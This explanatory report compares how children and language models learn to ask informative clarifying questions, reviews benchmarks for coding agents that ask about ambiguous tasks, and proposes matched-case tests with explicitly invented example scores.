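| Circuits: all outputs correct | 0% | 92% | 93% | 100% |
| Films: user's favorite recommended | 3% | 9% | 35% | 41% |
| Words: average attempts | 32.0 | 19.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

Written beliefs hardly mattered for the circuits because each test directly reveals part of the final answer. Film comparisons don't directly reveal which new film the user will like, so the player has to infer from them how much the user cares about each of eight qualities, then score all 40 films.

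Li and colleagues confirmed that this was the difficulty by changing one part at a time. When they gave the program's questions to the student without written beliefs, its recommendations barely improved. But when a program made the recommendation from the student's questions and the answers it received, much of the lost performance came back. The student had learned to ask reasonably well but couldn't use the answers.

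The quality of the teacher's questions mattered a lot. When the teaching program picked its questions at random, the student that learned only its questions and decisions solved 50% of the circuit games, compared with 92%. When the teacher was a language model with 70 billion parameters, the student solved almost none. It had learned to ask questions in the right format, but they were no better than its teacher's. Denney's eight-year-olds similarly copied both good and bad adult players.

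A more exact teacher wasn't always better. For the circuits, a student taught by a program that calculated its probabilities exactly solved only 64% of the games without written beliefs. That student copied the questions well but made more mistakes in its final answers. Li and colleagues suspect that the exact program's choices between equally good questions were harder to predict. They trained each version only once, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

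The student also had trouble recovering from its own mistakes. In about 2% of word games, it wrongly crossed the secret word off its list and then repeated the same guess until the game ended. The program never makes this mistake, so its examples never showed how to recover from it.

### When the skill doesn't carry over

Li and colleagues then trained students on two of the games and tested them on the third. In all three combinations, the students learned the games they had practiced but did about as well on the third as an untrained model, and one student showed signs of doing worse. The students had apparently learned procedures for particular games rather than how to find the most informative question in general.

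Other training carries over better. The model that Zhao and colleagues trained on incomplete math and medical questions also improved on incomplete science questions. On math problems from *QuestBench*, its accuracy rose from 32% to 54%. But all these tests have the same form, a question missing details that a user can supply. Decoding a circuit and recommending a film have much less in common. Training seems to carry over more easily to a new subject than to a new kind of task.

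Children also have trouble applying what they learn to new tasks. The children in Carmiol and Vinden's study didn't apply what they had learned about unclear messages to partly covered pictures. Carmiol and Vinden also cite earlier studies in which children learned to give clearer descriptions but had trouble doing so in a new task, even a closely similar one. Ruggeri and colleagues didn't test whether naming the features would help with new objects or whether the benefit would last.

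A general skill may still be teachable. Li and colleagues used one small model and at most two practice games at a time for this test. They also cite Qiu and colleagues (2025), whose models were trained to imitate a Bayesian program's predictions and carried the skill over to new kinds of recommendations, although those models didn't have to choose questions. A developer who wants an agent to ask well about both file deletion and travel plans should probably train it on both, and on many other tasks.

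### Can developers copy what works for children?

Like the six- and seven-year-olds who benefited from explaining, the model put what the evidence showed into words before going on. But the children came up with their own explanations, which were often wrong, and got no feedback, while the model practiced on thousands of correct examples. Writing out its beliefs also completed part of the calculation for its next move. Asking a model to explain its evidence without such training may not have the same effect.

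Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, tested a prompt of this sort, but for teaching rather than asking questions. A learner travels down a network of points, collecting rewards, but knows only some of the connections. The teacher sees the learner's route and can reveal one connection. A good teacher works out from the route what the learner probably doesn't know. People often use a shortcut and reveal a connection between high-reward points, but the learner may already know that connection.

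In an earlier experiment, people taught better when they first had to mark three connections that the learner probably didn't know, and they still did better after the marking step ended. Harootonian and colleagues gave the same exercise to language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models marked sensible connections, but their teaching didn't reliably improve, and some taught worse. Another exercise, marking the connections with the highest rewards, had encouraged people to use the shortcut, and it also lowered several models' scores.

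Most of the models already taught well without help, so they had little room to improve. Harootonian and colleagues suggest that thinking about what a learner knows takes effort for people, who may avoid it unless prompted, but that it may not take the same effort for models. They also suggest that a model may treat the marking step as a separate task and not use the result when it chooses what to teach.

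A method that helps children or adults is worth copying only if the model has the same difficulty. Naming the features helps a child who can't think of any. Listing the properties of numbers helped models in the number game because they weren't considering those properties on their own. An agent that already lists all three readings of "Delete the old reports" but then deletes all 20 reports without asking has a different difficulty. It needs training to use its list when deciding whether to ask.

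## Testing whether a system asks well

A test of whether a model asks well must distinguish good questions from lucky guesses and from a habit of asking. If every request in the test is vague, a model that asks about everything will do well. Psychologists who study children have had to solve much the same problem.

### Efficiency, effectiveness and success

Török, Stanciu and Ruggeri (2024), in *Children's information-search strategies*, distinguish three things that studies of question-asking often confuse:

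- Efficiency is how informative the questions were expected to be, measured by their average expected information gain (EIG).
- Effectiveness is how many questions the player needed.
- Success is whether the player found the answer at all.

In their example, a player has to find one of eight equally likely monsters. The best strategy is to ask about features that half of the remaining monsters share, which always takes three questions. A player who names one monster at a time might need seven questions, but has a 1 in 4 chance of finishing in one or two and so beating someone who uses the best strategy.

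Judging a system by how many questions it asks therefore rewards luck. Török and colleagues cite an experiment in which children under eight tended to count questions when judging which of two players was better at asking, while older children relied more on how informative the questions were.

A fair comparison of average EIG also has to account for the number of questions asked. The expected information from a guess rises as fewer monsters remain, from 0.54 bits with eight monsters to 1 bit with two. The unlucky guesser's seven questions therefore average 0.75 bits and the lucky guesser's two average 0.57, although both used the same strategy.

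Over hundreds of tasks, this kind of luck mostly evens out. But a model can still do well without asking if the most obvious answer is usually right. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, give the example of a medical test in which one model got 60% to 70% of the answers right before asking anything. In their own test, several versions of a problem look identical at first but have different hidden answers, so always guessing the most likely answer doesn't work.

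They also record whether a model obtained enough information to determine the answer, separately from whether its answer was right. This distinguishes models that had enough information but failed to use it from models that guessed correctly without it.

### Why a raw score says little

Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, had small models look for one of the world's 40 largest cities by asking yes-or-no questions, with a limit of 30 turns. Qwen3-8B won 77% of its games when it could see which cities were left but did not reason in writing first. That sounds respectable until one works out how well a player would do by naming cities from the list at random:

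| Player, with the list of cities in view | Games won | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Random guesser (calculated) | 75% | 19.1 |
| Qwen3-8B without written reasoning | 77% | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-8B with written reasoning | 100% | 8.9 |
| Qwen3-30B with written reasoning | 100% | 7.1 |
| Best possible player (calculated) | 100% | 5.8 |

The two calculated rows show that Qwen3-8B did barely better than chance without written reasoning, and that the larger model was already close to the best possible result.

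When Qwen3-8B could not see the list of 40 cities and did not reason in writing, it won only 8% of its games. Yet by the end, its questions had removed 4.95 of the original 5.32 bits of uncertainty, leaving few cities on the list that fit the answers. The model may have failed to use the answers, but it also didn't know which cities were on the list, so many others may still have seemed possible. Török and colleagues raise the same problem with children.

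Changing the probabilities can also show whether a system adapts its questions to them. In Ruggeri and Lombrozo's study, where participants asked questions to find out why a man was late, children asked worse questions than young adults but adapted to the probabilities about as much. A single score would have shown only that their questions were worse.

### Two benchmarks for coding agents

*ClarEval* starts with 750 clear programming problems. GPT-4o rewrote each one in three ways: by leaving out the goal, by leaving out a condition, and by replacing a precise word with a vague one, such as "sort" with "organize". Three software engineers checked the resulting 2,250 tasks. A scripted program plays the user for up to five turns. If an agent's question matches an expected keyword, the program gives a prepared answer. Otherwise, it replies that there are no specific requirements.

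The test covered eleven agents, including these four:

| Agent | Missing details recovered | Average turn of recovery | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT5-Coder | 95% | 1.49 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 93% | 1.90 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 64% | 2.40 | 0.37 |
| CodeLlama-70B | 39% | 1.60 | 0.28 |

The average number of turns leaves out details the agent never recovers, which is the only reason CodeLlama looks faster than Claude on that measure. The combined score corrects for this by counting those details as 0. A detail counts as 1 if the agent recovers it in the first turn, 0.63 in the second, and 0.5 in the third.

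For *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed one to three details from each of 419 programming problems. One of the resulting problems includes the phrase "the square of A + B", which could mean (A + B)² or A² + B. A model has up to six rounds, and in each it must either ask one question or write the program. GPT-4o judges whether the question matches a missing detail. If it does, the model gets the answer; otherwise, it is told that there is no ambiguity on that point.

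The main measure gives less credit for late questions:

Question score = Σ hᵢ / log₂(i + 1), divided by the highest possible sum for that number of questions

Here hᵢ is 1 if question i asks about a new missing detail and 0 otherwise. A second measure, the round score, is 1 if the model uses the right number of rounds and falls as the model uses more or fewer.

| Model | Questions per task | Question score | Round score | Working programs | Working programs, nothing missing |
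|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.26 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 27.2% | 35.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 38.2% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.22 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 29.8% | 43.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.54 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 39.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 27.7% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 41.1% | 52.5% |

The tasks called for 1.65 questions on average, and most models asked fewer. Gemini asked more than enough, but often about the wrong things. Claude asked slightly fewer questions when Fang and colleagues turned on its reasoning. All these models are now old.

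DeepSeek was the best at asking questions, but GPT-5 wrote the most working programs. Missing details lowered Claude's share of working programs by 10.6 percentage points and DeepSeek's by 10.9, even though Claude asked less than a fifth as many questions. Claude may have guessed many of the details correctly or remembered the original problems, which are public.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better on *ClarEval*, where its first reply covered 85% of the key points it should have asked about. The instructions in both tests were to ask if a task was ambiguous, though *ClarEval* also included an instruction not to guess. The larger difference is probably that the gaps in *ClarEval* are more obvious. Nobody can write a function to "process" a list without knowing what to do with it, but a problem with one sentence missing can still look complete.

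### What the scores miss

Neither benchmark reports how often agents ask about tasks that are already clear. *ClarEval* also penalizes needless questions only lightly, because it counts turns, and ten questions in one message count the same as one. In a check of the scripted user, GPT-4o judged 200 turns from two of the best agents. In 111 of them, the agent had not effectively asked for any of the missing information.

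*ClarifyCodeBench* counts each question, but its main measure has a different flaw, which is that a model can score higher by stopping too early. Suppose three details are missing. A model that asks about one of them and then writes the program gets a question score of 1, because it asked the best possible single question. A model that recovers all three but asks a useless second question gets 0.91. The round score is higher for the second model, 0.84 to 0.5, but it doesn't depend on what the questions were about, so a model that asked three useless questions would get full marks.

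A newer benchmark penalizes both mistakes. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, combine precision, the share of questions that were relevant, with recall, the share of gaps that the agent resolved:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that resolves 80% of the gaps but asks 50 questions, only 8% of them relevant, scores 14.5%. The researchers also kept only tasks that models almost never passed without asking, so lucky guesses have little effect on the results.

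Two models can match on one part of the score and differ on the other. On database tasks, 54% of Claude Opus 4.6's questions were relevant, the same share as GPT-5.4's, but Claude resolved 61% of the gaps and GPT-5.4 only 23%. Even so, Claude passed only 39% of the tasks, compared with 91% when it had all the information from the start.

All three benchmarks rely on a list of the right questions. A sensible question that isn't on the list counts as a mistake, and in *ClarifyCodeBench* it also gets a reply that may be false. Using a model as the judge is probably a smaller problem. GPT-4o agreed closely with people on which questions matched the *ClarifyCodeBench* list, but that doesn't show the list is complete.

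Simulated users are another weakness of these tests. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people with 31 models that played customers in the same 165 tasks in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. The customer-service agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, who were more cooperative and gave more details at the start. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) also found that an agent's success rate could vary by 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user.

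Simulators are also difficult to check. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users ten kinds of faults, such as approving broken work or pursuing the wrong goal. Three existing sets of checks each caught only five or six of them. A practical compromise is to run most of a test with simulated users and repeat part of it with people, to see whether the same systems still perform best.

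Finally, a test can't show whether a model asks at the right times if questions carry no penalty. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) describes a building game in which models asked on almost every unclear trial when there was no penalty. The researchers then deducted 5 points per question, with 10 points for a correct structure and −10 for a wrong one. If asking guarantees a correct structure, a model that asks scores 5 points. A model that doesn't ask can expect 20p − 10, where p is its chance of being right, so it should ask if p is below 75%. Without a penalty, it should ask whenever p is below 100%, so the models' earlier behavior was sensible.

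### Testing with matched cases

A better test presents the same situation twice with one thing changed, and scores how the system's behavior changes. The squeaky-ball experiments did this by comparing balls that someone picked with balls that fell out of the box. This design is easier to use with AI systems than with children, because a model in a new conversation doesn't remember the first version.

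Four pairs would cover much of what an agent has to do. The first three use the folder of old reports, with no archive to move files to and the same penalties as before (1 for leftovers, 20 for wrong deletions and 0.5 for asking).

| What changes | First version | Second version | What a competent system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of readings | "Delete the four finance reports from 2023" | "Delete the old reports" | Acts, then asks |
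| Source of the examples | The user picks two finance reports as examples of what to delete | A program picks the same two from the folder at random, and the user confirms that they should go | Deletes the four finance reports, then asks |
| Cost of an error | The user picks two finance reports, and leftovers do little harm | A client can open the folder tonight, so leftovers cost 10 | Deletes the four finance reports, then asks |
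| Probabilities | Any of eight folders could be the one the user means | One of the eight has a probability of 70% | Asks about half of the folders, then about the likely one |

The expected regret of acting explains the second and third pairs. It is 0.17 if the user chose the examples, 0.67 if they came up at random, and 1.67 if a client can look tonight.

In the fourth pair, the agent may ask only yes-or-no questions. It is best to ask about half of the folders when all are equally likely. But when one folder is much more likely than the others, asking about that folder gives 0.88 bits of information, while asking about any half of the folders gives 0.66.

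Each failure suggests a different missing mechanism:

| Failure | What the system probably lacks |
|---|---|
| Acts on both the clear and the unclear instruction | It doesn't notice the other readings, or notices them and guesses |
| Asks about both the clear and the unclear instruction | It asks out of habit |
| Treats chosen and random examples alike | It doesn't consider how someone came to pick the examples |
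| Treats cheap and costly errors alike | It doesn't weigh the consequences of a mistake |
| Asks the same kind of question whatever the probabilities | It has learned a form of question, not how to find the most informative one |

The first pair helps to interpret the others, because a system that never asks will also act in both versions of the second and third pairs. Its results there show little about how it interprets examples or weighs consequences. To find out whether such a system notices ambiguity at all, a tester can start a new conversation and have it list the files that each reading of the instruction covers.

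The two versions must not differ in other ways that reveal whether the system should ask. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) describes a test that sensibly includes clear cases, but these list only one candidate. A system could therefore learn when to ask just by counting candidates.

Running every pair with more than one prompt also helps. In *Ambig-DS* (2026), a test of data-science agents, a prompt that encouraged questions led agents to ask more about both ambiguous and fully specified tasks. A prompt that discouraged questions led them to ask less about both, and they often picked an interpretation without saying so. The wording changed how much the agents asked but did not reliably improve their ability to tell when to ask.

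A system may reasonably treat a question as more of a nuisance than the tester does. The tester can allow for this by stating the penalties in the prompt, or by looking mainly at whether the system asks more often when mistakes become more serious, as even a system that rarely asks should.

### One pair with invented scores

Suppose a tester runs the third pair on three systems, with 50 conversations for each version. The systems and their scores below are invented. The average penalty comes from the expected regret of deleting the four finance reports and the penalty for asking, assuming every question gets a clear answer.

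| System | Asks when leftovers do little harm | Asks when a client can look | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy | 0% | 100% | 0.33 |
| A (invented) | 10% | 90% | 0.41 |
| B (invented) | 90% | 90% | 0.54 |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 0.71 |
| C (invented) | 10% | 10% | 0.88 |

A test with only the client's folder would rate A and B as equally good, and one with only the ordinary folder would rate A and C as equally good. Only A changes its behavior when the penalties change. B beats the coin flip because it asks nearly every time, which is a fairly good policy under these penalties. B would score worse if most of the test used the ordinary folder.

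The tester would next look at the first pair. If B also asks about the clear instruction, it probably needs practice with requests that it can carry out without asking. If C asks about "Delete the old reports" when the instruction comes without examples, it can notice ambiguity, and its problem is more likely to be with judging when a question is worth asking.

Real results would rarely be this clear. With 50 conversations per version, two rates near 50% can differ by almost 20 points by chance. If a system asked 45% of the time in one version and 55% in the other, testers would need several hundred more conversations to tell whether it takes the cost into account.
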